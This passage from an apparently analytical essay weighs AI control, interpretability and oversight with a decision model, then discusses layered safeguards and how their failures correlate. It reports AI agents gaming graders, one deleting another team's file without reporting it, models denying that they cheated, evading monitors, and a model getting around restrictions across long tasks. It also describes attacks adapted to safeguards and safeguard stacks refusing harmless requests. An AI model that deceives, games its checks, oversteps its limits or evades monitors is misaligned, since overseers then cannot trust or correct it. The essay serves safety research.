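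| 60% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

With the lower figure, control overtakes oversight when q reaches 56%. Interpretability still beats control when q is below 46% and oversight when q is above 80%, but it never ranks first, so the mixture theorem implies that some split of effort between control and oversight does better. If benefit is proportional to effort, putting 30% into control and 70% into oversight would avert 0.32 of the deceptive failures and 0.45 of the rewarded errors, compared with 0.25 and 0.4 for interpretability.

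The overall chance of catastrophe doesn't appear in the model. Doubling it would double what every approach averts and leave their order unchanged. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) similarly calls interpretability a "no-regrets move" because people need to understand AI systems whether the odds of catastrophe are high or low. He thinks the odds should affect how much people spend on it but not whether they pursue it. In the model, interpretability with the higher figure averts at least 40% of failures whatever q is, but it beats the alternatives over less than a quarter of the possible values of q.

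### The case that control targets the wrong failures

The best-known argument for a low q is in Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Wentworth distinguishes early AI of roughly human ability, which could greatly speed up research, from superintelligence. Control focuses on scheming by the early systems, but Wentworth thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence and only a small part from such scheming.

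In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI returns "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer safely, because testing it would mean building the superintelligence. The company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. The early AI never tries to deceive anyone, so stopping it from scheming would not have helped.

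Wentworth says that many researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2% to 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for scheming but thinks the total risk is much higher. The difference matters because q is a ratio. Someone who gives successful scheming a 10% chance and catastrophe of any kind a 12% chance has a q of 83%, and should put control first. Someone who gives scheming the same 10% but catastrophe 50% has a q of 20%, and should put control last. (These two people are illustrations.)

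The model also treats each failure as a single event, but Wentworth's stages happen in sequence, so people who avoid the early catastrophe could still face the later one. Suppose deception might cause an early catastrophe and, if it doesn't, rewarded errors have a 50% chance of causing a later one. With the same shares as before, oversight gives the best chance of getting through both stages when q is below about 56%, and interpretability does when q is between about 56% and 95%. Control leads only above that, because 45% of the early catastrophes it prevents are followed by a later one.

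However, some of the failures on Wentworth's list also weaken the case for oversight. In some versions of the story, the company's leaders never ask for alignment research, or the organization is too clumsy to carry out the solution its researchers found. None of the three approaches would do much to prevent these failures. If half of all non-deceptive failures were like this, every approach's figure for non-deceptive failures would halve. In the original model, interpretability would then lead between 29% and 50%, and control would lead above 50%.

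Other items on the list cast doubt on particular figures. A tool might correctly show that an AI isn't scheming without showing that its research is right. An AI asked to criticize its own proposal might give persuasive arguments with fatal gaps. The second problem concerns oversight directly. If oversight averted less than 40% of rewarded errors, interpretability would do better than oversight in both cases, and therefore at any value of q, however low.

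Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, replied to Wentworth that the post describes control's limitations reasonably but doesn't show that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is robustly good. He also says a proper estimate would be complicated because it would have to consider, for example, whether escaped AI systems might push developers into building a superintelligence that they couldn't control and otherwise wouldn't have built. If so, control would also prevent some of the later failures, and its 0.1 for rewarded errors would be too low.

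Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of models as part of control only when the models are scheming. This leaves most of the slop problem outside control, which supports a low figure for rewarded errors.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a funder with a q of 20% could rank oversight first and still give control a fifth of the budget, if the first researchers to work on control would accomplish more than the last ones added to oversight. About eight months after the post, Wentworth commented that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's two possibilities affect the ranking differently. If scheming is unlikely, q is low, but if it is easy to fix, control's deception figure may be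 high while further research on it is worth less.

### How much deception interpretability would catch

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects neither interpretability nor methods based on behaviour to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a major breakthrough. He used to accept a common argument for interpretability, that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal activity. He now rejects it because he thinks it requires methods based on behaviour to meet a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. The best tools for reading models make errors, and models seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition.

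This argument weakens the case for interpretability in the model less than its title suggests. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while the model requires only 45%. He also thinks interpretability is worth funding for systems short of superintelligence, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers trained on an AI model's internal activity, because they "actually work". His remark that interpretability would "probably" not be his first choice for early systems is more relevant to the ranking.

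Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that finding none "tells us little". Interpretability's value therefore depends on how people respond when they find none. If they drop other precautions, interpretability could avert fewer failures than assumed in the model, or even cause some.

The ranking also depends on what developers do after finding a deceptive model. In a comment on Nanda's essay, a control researcher pointed out that developers may need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or to use a model safely when they already know it is scheming, and doubted that interpretability helps much with either. Suppose interpretability reveals 75% of deceptive models, and people believe the result and act on it in time in 60% of those cases. Interpretability then averts 45% of deceptive failures. If people act in only a third of those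 cases, it averts 25% and drops out of the ranking, even though it detects just as many deceptive models.

Research since Nanda's essay gives some reason for optimism about the readings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which Opus believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

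Results for individual neurons are more mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If Cammarata is right, one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism is weaker. Still, understanding most neurons might not be enough to recognize a plan to deceive, because such a plan could involve many of them.

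In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

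These changes are evidence about what two leading teams expect to be useful. They make it less likely that interpretability will soon be a complete check on deception. But research into the causes of unwanted behaviour could help with rewarded errors, which supports giving interpretability a substantial figure for those errors. If its deception figure stays at 0.45, interpretability needs to avert about 29% of rewarded errors to lead at any value of q.

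### How many errors oversight would prevent

The debate experiments described earlier offer the most direct evidence on oversight. Expressed as the share of errors that debate removed, their results vary widely:

| Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mathematics, at each method's peak | 72.6% | 74.7% | 8% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | about 85% | 90% | about a third fewer |
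| Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge | about 85% | 79% | about 40% more, possibly by chance |

None of these figures is close to 60%, but they don't measure the quantity used in the model. The mathematics experiment compared debate with another form of AI feedback, not with training without oversight. Its peak results also leave out debate's main advantage, which appeared later in training, when only the model trained with the other feedback learned to fool its judge, the kind of failure counted here as a rewarded error.

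There is even less evidence about how oversight scales. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a model with a weaker judge, which is too few to show how fast debate's benefit shrinks as the gap between the two grows. Researchers can also measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, so they have to use weak judges to simulate cases where nobody knows the answer.

When AI agents work together, rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejection reduced the copying, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The behavior also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier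 seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A reviewer that judges each piece of work correctly could therefore prevent fewer failures than its accuracy suggests.

### What cheating rates reveal about q

Rewarded errors should be easier to study than deception, because today's models already exploit flaws in how people grade them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space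 in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's tests. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
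| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models rarely cheat on this test, but that doesn't by itself show that rewarded errors are nearly solved or that q should be higher. The test can count only cheating that Gray Swan recognizes, so a model that had learned to produce convincing but wrong research could still have a low rate. And because q compares deception with rewarded errors as sources of serious failure, a low rate of cheating would raise it only if deception hadn't become rarer as well.

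Some cheating is also hard to assign to one of the model's two cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The cheating looks like a rewarded error, but the denial looks like deception. Anyone estimating q therefore needs a rule for such cases, such as counting a failure as deceptive only if it would not have happened without the concealment.

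Rewarded errors may also lead to deception. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Gray Swan's rates don't measure this, but InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If better oversight prevented the original cheating, it might also prevent some later deception, in which case its deception figure of 0.2 would be too low. At 0.45, oversight would match interpretability on deception and beat it on rewarded errors, and control would lead only when q was above 77%.

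The incident counts in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* are a poor basis for estimating q. The evaluation group METR collects only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, which excludes most rewarded errors. Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) involved both deception and an agent exceeding its instructions, and using that share as q would put interpretability first.

A much larger collection has the opposite problem of including almost anything. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. It classes 43.4% as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 0.4% as hidden backdoors, with some reports in several classes. The reports are unverified, and they omit any subtle errors and successful deceptions that users never noticed.

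A sample of ordinary use avoids some of this selection. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2%, and of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Estimating q also requires knowing how many sessions ended in equally serious errors without deception. If 2% of sessions ended in serious deception, interpretability would lead when between 1% and 2.5% ended in serious rewarded errors. Nobody knows how common those errors are, and failed coding sessions may be a poor guide to catastrophes.

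### The inputs that nobody has measured well

None of the model's seven inputs, q and the six shares, has been measured well. The evidence is best for interpretability against deception and oversight against rewarded errors, where researchers at least have controlled tests. For control against deception, developers can test their limits on current models, but the AI Security Institute warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The other three shares are close to guesses. For instance, hardly anyone has tried to measure how much control reduces rewarded errors, because control's supporters don't recommend it for that purpose.

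Better measurements of the shares would most help people whose q is near 50%. At 50%, interpretability leads oversight by only 2.5 percentage points, so lowering either of interpretability's figures by 0.05 would erase the lead. At 20%, oversight stays ahead until its figure for rewarded errors falls from 0.6 to about 0.46. At 80%, control stays ahead until its deception figure falls from 0.6 to about 0.53.

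### How the answer changes with capability

Control depends on a model's being unable to overcome its limits, so its deception figure should fall as models become more capable. Changing only that figure is enough to remove either control or interpretability from the ranking:

| Share of deceptive failures that control averts | Oversight leads | Interpretability leads | Control leads |
|---|---|---|---|
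| 0.9 (weaker models) | Below 42% | Never | Above 42% |
| 0.6 (the original model) | Below 44% | 44% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 0.3 (stronger models) | Below 44% | Above 44% | Never |

Wentworth says control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks control probably still reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, but doesn't define the term exactly. The lowest row may therefore describe systems much more capable than the first ones that could speed up research.

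However, the table makes the other two approaches look better than they should, because it holds their figures fixed. More capable models are likely to produce work that is harder to judge, and Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to be highly reliable against superintelligence either. The ranking depends on which assumption weakens fastest. If interpretability's deception figure fell to 0.25 while control's fell only to 0.5, interpretability would never lead, and control would overtake oversight at 62.5%.

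There is some evidence about the order. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This decline is part of Anthropic's case for reading internal activity directly. Less informative written reasoning may harm control less than it seems to, since the control researcher who replied to Nanda says that control research has so far basically assumed that written reasoning is unavailable.

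The value of q could also rise or fall as models become more capable. A model needs a certain level of ability to plan a deception, which suggests a higher q for stronger models. But stronger models will also do more work that people can't check, which gives rewarded errors more opportunities to cause harm and could lower q.

### Deploying a system and funding research

A developer about to release a model can reduce the uncertainty about q by testing the model. If an agent cheats in more than half of its runs, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, rewarded errors are an obvious concern whatever future systems are like. Even the leading approach may not be enough, since at a q of 56%, interpretability ranks first in the original model but would leave 57% of failures unprevented.

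A funder needs to know how much another grant would change each figure. The original case for control includes the claim that developers can meet its standard for early systems without fundamental research breakthroughs. If that is right, control is a strong candidate for immediate use, but much of the remaining work is implementation by companies. Interpretability and oversight may benefit more from further research.

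As an illustration, suppose that one more grant would have these effects on the figures:

| | Deception | Rewarded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.02 | 0 |
| Interpretability | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Oversight | 0 | +0.04 |

A grant for interpretability now beats a grant for control in both cases, so control is never the best choice for a grant. Oversight is the best choice when q is below 50%, and interpretability is best when q is above 50%. Someone with a q of 80% should therefore rely on control when deploying a system today but give the next grant to interpretability.

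The ranking can also change in control's favor. The control researcher who replied to Nanda considers interpretability a worse target for research effort, because detecting deception solves only part of the problem. If the grant raised control's deception figure by 0.05 instead of 0.02, control would be the best choice for anyone with a q above 44%, and interpretability would not be the best choice at any q. Shlegeris expects future control research to focus more on getting useful work out of scheming models, a newer and less developed problem than preventing sudden catastrophes. A funder who expects rapid progress on that problem has a reason to use 0.05.

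## Comparing combinations of approaches

Developers can use control, interpretability and oversight together when they deploy a model, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explain that developers combine safeguards because every individual technique has limitations. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes the aim as layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Developers therefore often compare combinations of approaches.

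### When an extra layer can't hurt

Suppose harm occurs only if every layer in a bundle fails, and adding a layer requires no extra resources and doesn't affect the others. The bundle then works in every state where at least one of its layers works. A bundle of X and Z therefore dominates X alone state by state, and is no more likely to fail under any prior, however closely the failures of X and Z are correlated.

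Taken literally, this result implies using every approach at once. In practice, it means that a low chance of working isn't by itself an objection to adding a layer, but the resources the layer would use and any interference with other layers are.

The layers also have to protect against the same harm. Bengio and colleagues' diagram of defence in depth includes watermarking, which helps people trace AI-generated content. Watermarking could help with some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't stop a model from sabotaging research.

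State-by-state dominance carries over from single approaches to bundles. If X works wherever Y does, X and Z together work wherever Y and Z do. Dominance across a set of priors doesn't carry over. Suppose everyone agrees that X fails 10% of the time and Y fails 15% of the time, so X is ahead. Z, which is already in use, fails 20% of the time. If X fails only when Z does, adding X leaves a 10% chance that both fail. If Y's failures are independent of Z's, adding Y leaves only a 3% chance. Y is the worse approach but the better addition. (These figures, and others without a named source, are illustrations.)

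### How often layers fail together

If two layers fail with probabilities p and q, the probability that both fail has these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

For layers that fail 20% and 30% of the time, the probability is between 0% and 20%. If they are independent, it is 6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact figure for any correlation r between the failures:

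P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table compares this pair with a single, more reliable layer that fails 10% of the time:

| Correlation | Both layers fail | Share of the first layer's failures in which the second also fails | Pair compared with the single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% | 0% | Better |
| 0 | 6% | 30% | Better |
| 0.22 | 10% | 50% | Equal |
| 0.5 | 15% | 76% | Worse |
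| 0.76 | 20% | 100% | Worse |

The ranking flips at a correlation of about 0.22. If reasonable priors allow anything from 0 to 0.5, the pair and the single layer are incomparable. Few people have a clear opinion about a correlation, so it may be easier to ask them how often the second layer would fail when the first has failed. If the answer is less than half, they should prefer the pair. The correlation can't go above 0.76 here because the layers fail at different rates, so even a moderate correlation can mean most failures overlap.

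The assumption of independence matters far more when there are more layers. Dung and Mai consider ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten layers at once, such as a model that can deceive every check, makes the bundle fail at least 1% of the time, which is 100 million times the rate for independent layers.

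When a system has three or more layers, knowing how often each pair fails together isn't enough to tell how often all of them do. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and each pair fails together 4% of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from 0% to 4% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All the models were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on so few problems.

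### Evidence on safeguards that fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One was a set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were AI judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
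|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The rules missed more actions than the second judge did, but they were the better addition to the first judge. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang also found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' misses by a fifth, which would have looked like progress to a developer who measured only the rules, but they caught nothing that the rest of the stack had missed.

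Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges but couldn't establish that they were independent. The result also comes from a setting where nobody was adapting their attacks to the safeguards. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases from areas they didn't cover well.

AI judges make many of the same mistakes, even on a large and varied panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since people disagreed about them too. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.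 At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above about 2.6.

A correlation of 0.39 is well above 0.22, the point past which the single layer does better. If the two layers that fail 20% and 30% of the time were AI judges with this correlation, they would fail together about 13% of the time and do worse than the single layer. If they were instead a set of rules and a judge, with a correlation near zero, they would do better than the single layer.

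The errors of AI judges may also become more correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and warns of correlated failures when AI systems oversee one another. A bundle of AI judges could therefore lose its lead even as each judge improves.

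Layers can also share a blind spot because of how people design them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that had got around its restrictions during long tasks. Many of the existing controls checked one action at a time, so a harmful sequence of acceptable-looking steps could pass them all. More controls of that type would have had the same weakness. OpenAI instead added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence, and made other changes. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity.

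Attackers can weaken a combination further by searching for weaknesses that its layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using attacks adapted to each safeguard. One safeguard stopped nearly every attack on the main model, so they also tested the other six without it. The best of the six still let 65% of attacks succeed. Based on the separate test results, all six together should have reduced this to 47%, but the measured figure was 57%. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

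### Which failure modes pairs of techniques share

Nobody has run tests like these on most of the techniques Dung and Mai compare, so their table of failure modes is the best available guide to which ones might fail together. The table below counts the failure modes each pair of techniques shares in the published ratings. A range means the count depends on cells marked unclear.

| | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
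|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0–1 | 1 |
| AI feedback | | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0–2 | 1 |
| Weak-to-strong | | | 5 | 2 | 0–2 | 1 |
| Debate | | | | 1 | 0–3 | 1–2 |
| Representation engineering | | | | | 0 | 1 |
| Scientist AI | | | | | | 1 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, the three easiest techniques to adopt, share five or six failure modes with one another. Combining them may therefore add little protection against the conditions in the table.

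Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. The only failure mode these two approaches share is bad generalization from alignment training. Of the two, only representation engineering could fail because of early deception, and only debate could fail because of the other conditions in the table.

Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes, even if Scientist AI gets the cross for capability gains that the paper's text supports. They aren't necessarily the better pair, though, because a different failure mode could defeat each technique. For example, if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and models learn to deceive early in training, neither technique provides protection, but debate might.

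The ranking of the two pairs depends on debate's safety tax. If developers would refuse debate whenever they refused Scientist AI, everything that defeats Scientist AI in the table would also defeat debate. Scientist AI would then be at least as good as debate in every state, and the pair containing Scientist AI would be at least as good as the pair containing debate. If developers would accept debate's tax but might refuse Scientist AI's higher tax, the two pairs are incomparable.

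To see where the ranking flips, suppose developers accept debate's tax, and refusal by developers is the only thing that can defeat Scientist AI. Early deception and bad generalization each have a 30% chance, there is a 50% chance that at least one of debate's other failure modes occurs, and all of these are independent. Treating every failure mode as fatal gives:

Debate with representation engineering: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 40.5% chance of failure

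Scientist AI with representation engineering: 51% × the chance that developers refuse Scientist AI

The 51% is the chance that early deception, bad generalization or both occur. The pair with debate is better if developers are more than about 79% likely to refuse Scientist AI. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for it, but suggest that publicly funded projects might, because they face less competitive pressure. A government and a company could therefore reasonably choose different pairs.

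It is also unclear whether the approaches in either pair would work together. According to Dung and Mai, developers can easily add representation engineering to today's standard training. Debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which isn't how companies train models now. Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training methods, and only substantial experiments could show whether it can be combined with existing techniques. A more practical version of the second pair might apply representation engineering to an ordinary agent and use Scientist AI to check the agent's actions, though Dung and Mai think collusion might be a problem in that role.

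Finally, the counts leave out narrower failure modes, such as representation engineering's dependence on stable patterns inside the model. These affect only one layer of a pair, but they make that layer less reliable. Failure modes that the two layers don't share can still have a common cause. For example, a race between companies could make developers refuse Scientist AI and rush the training that representation engineering depends on.

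### How an extra layer can do harm

An added layer is worth its cost only if it prevents enough of the failures that the existing layers miss. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100 and the first layer fails 20% of the time. A second layer that fails 30% of the time and costs 5 is worth adding only if both layers fail together less than 15% of the time, which means the correlation between their failures must be below about 0.49.

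Combining safeguards may make a system refuse harmless requests that no single safeguard would refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. Sixty were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, and the full stack refused those 60 plus 23 others. The safeguards had interfered with one another, partly because some of them changed the text or the model activity that others then examined.

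Interference can also make a bundle less safe than one of its layers. Training can damage monitoring, as with the accidental penalty on written reasoning that Dragan and Popa describe. Suppose a monitor fails 10% of the time when used alone. A developer adds a training method that fails 20% of the time but also teaches the model to hide what the monitor looks for, which raises the monitor's failure rate to 60%. Even if the two then fail independently, they fail together 12% of the time, which is worse than the 10% failure rate of the monitor alone.

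People can also undo the benefit of a layer. After the September 11 attacks led to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites, Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons: backups often share a cause of failure, people check less carefully when they know others are checking, and people take more risks when they feel protected. Norman adds that dedicated workers get around safety measures that slow them down, for instance by propping open locked doors.

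Taking more risks is especially dangerous when developers wrongly assume that layers are independent. Suppose a developer using one of Yang's judges, which misses 10.5% of dangerous actions, adds the second and expects the pair to miss 1.1%. The developer then lets agents attempt 9.5 times as many dangerous actions, expecting the number of misses to stay the same. Because the pair misses 5.2%, the number of misses rises almost fivefold.

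## Choosing and reporting when no approach is ahead under every prior

When a partial order leaves approaches incomparable, developers and funders still have to act, so they need a further rule for choosing. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same values and priors, so people should settle on a rule and explain their choice of it before they see which approach it favours.

### Rules for choosing among undominated approaches

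Fast, Slow and General, from the earlier example, show how the rules differ. Fast is worth 1 if AI progress is sudden and 0 if it is gradual, Slow is worth 0 and 1, and General is worth 0.45 either way. Reasonable credences in sudden progress run from 30% to 70%. (These values, and others without a named source, are illustrations.)

| | Fast | Slow | General | Even split between Fast and Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
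| Expected value at a best guess of 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Lowest expected value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Largest regret | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Someone who acts on a best guess of 60% chooses Fast. Acting on a best guess always produces a choice, and that choice is never General, which isn't best under any prior. But the choice changes at 50%, so a colleague whose best guess is 40% would choose Slow.

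The worst-case rule selects General if people can't split their effort between approaches. So does the rule of minimizing the largest regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one under the same prior. If people can split their effort without losing value, both rules select the split.

Under the regret rule, adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others they pick. Suppose splitting is impossible and someone proposes a fourth approach, Gamble, worth 1.7 if progress is sudden and −1 if it is gradual. Gamble's largest regret is 0.89, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But adding it raises General's largest regret to 0.44, while Fast's stays at 0.40, so people following the rule would switch from General to Fast.

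The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed choosing in two stages. People first keep only the options that are best under some prior, then choose among those by a second criterion that reflects their values. The first stage removes General. If the second criterion is the worst case, Fast and Slow then tie at 0.30. Applying the worst-case rule to all three options selects General, so the order of the steps matters.

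The most permissive rule allows any undominated option. People can then decide on other grounds, such as which approach their staff know how to use. This is reasonable for a single choice but can go badly wrong in a series of choices.

### When to wait for evidence

If people could learn whether progress will be sudden before choosing, they would get 1 in either state, minus whatever the delay takes off the payoff. Neither Fast nor Slow is ever worth more than 0.7, so waiting is the best option under every prior if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 0.3. If the delay reduces it by more than 0.5, the even split beats waiting under every prior. Most research is less conclusive. If a study identified the right state 80% of the time, waiting for it would be best under every prior only if the delay reduced the payoff by less than 0.1.

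Evidence can also increase disagreement. Suppose everyone gives a 50% chance that a model is deceptive, but their estimates of the chance that a probe classifies it correctly range from 30% to 90%. If the probe indicates deception, their estimates of the chance of deception will range from 30% to 90%. If it indicates honesty, they will range from 10% to 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this effect dilation. Dilation is a reason to study the probe's reliability before relying on its readings.

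Evidence can't narrow a set of priors that includes both 0% and 100%, because no evidence changes either one. If the priors instead range from 1% to 99%, a result 100 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false would raise the bottom of the range to about 50%.

No rule suits every decision. The worst-case rule is easiest to defend when a mistake could be irreversible, as with deploying a dangerous system, but the options must then include not deploying. A funder making many small grants can usually split the money among approaches. Acting on a best guess makes most sense when the possible losses are modest, or when the remaining options are so close that the choice matters little.

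### Two bets that a cautious person might refuse

Some philosophers think that a rational person should never have a set of priors in the first place. The best-known argument is by Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and it concerns two bets on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
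| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

A person knows that they will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and that their beliefs won't change in between. If their credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B has one between −$7.50 and $10, so neither bet is comparable with refusing it. If they may choose any undominated option, they may refuse A and then refuse B, ending with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed them $5.

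Refusing both bets loses no money, but accepting both leaves a person better off whether or not the claim is true. Someone with a single credence would never refuse both, because they would accept A if their credence was below 60% and B if it was above 40%.

Elga considers several ways to avoid the problem. The person could narrow their range to between 60% and 80% after refusing A, but then they would be changing their mind about the rain without new evidence. They could refuse A and plan to accept B. But if they care only about money, B has the same possible payoffs as it would if they had never heard of A, so it is hard to see why they should stick to the plan. They could also bet as if their credence were 45%, the middle of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth exactly $45 to them, which is as precise as the credence they were trying to avoid.

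Defenders of sets of priors reply in two ways. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that at least one decision rule for imprecise credences avoids the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has accepted that such a rule exists, though it has counterintuitive results in other decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires across a series of choices. They think a rule can be legitimate even if it lets someone refuse both bets.

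Elga's argument is about one person's credences, so it is less of a threat to comparisons of alignment approaches than it may seem. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might rationally have different precise credences. A set of several experts' priors can just be a record of such a disagreement, even if each expert's credences are precise.

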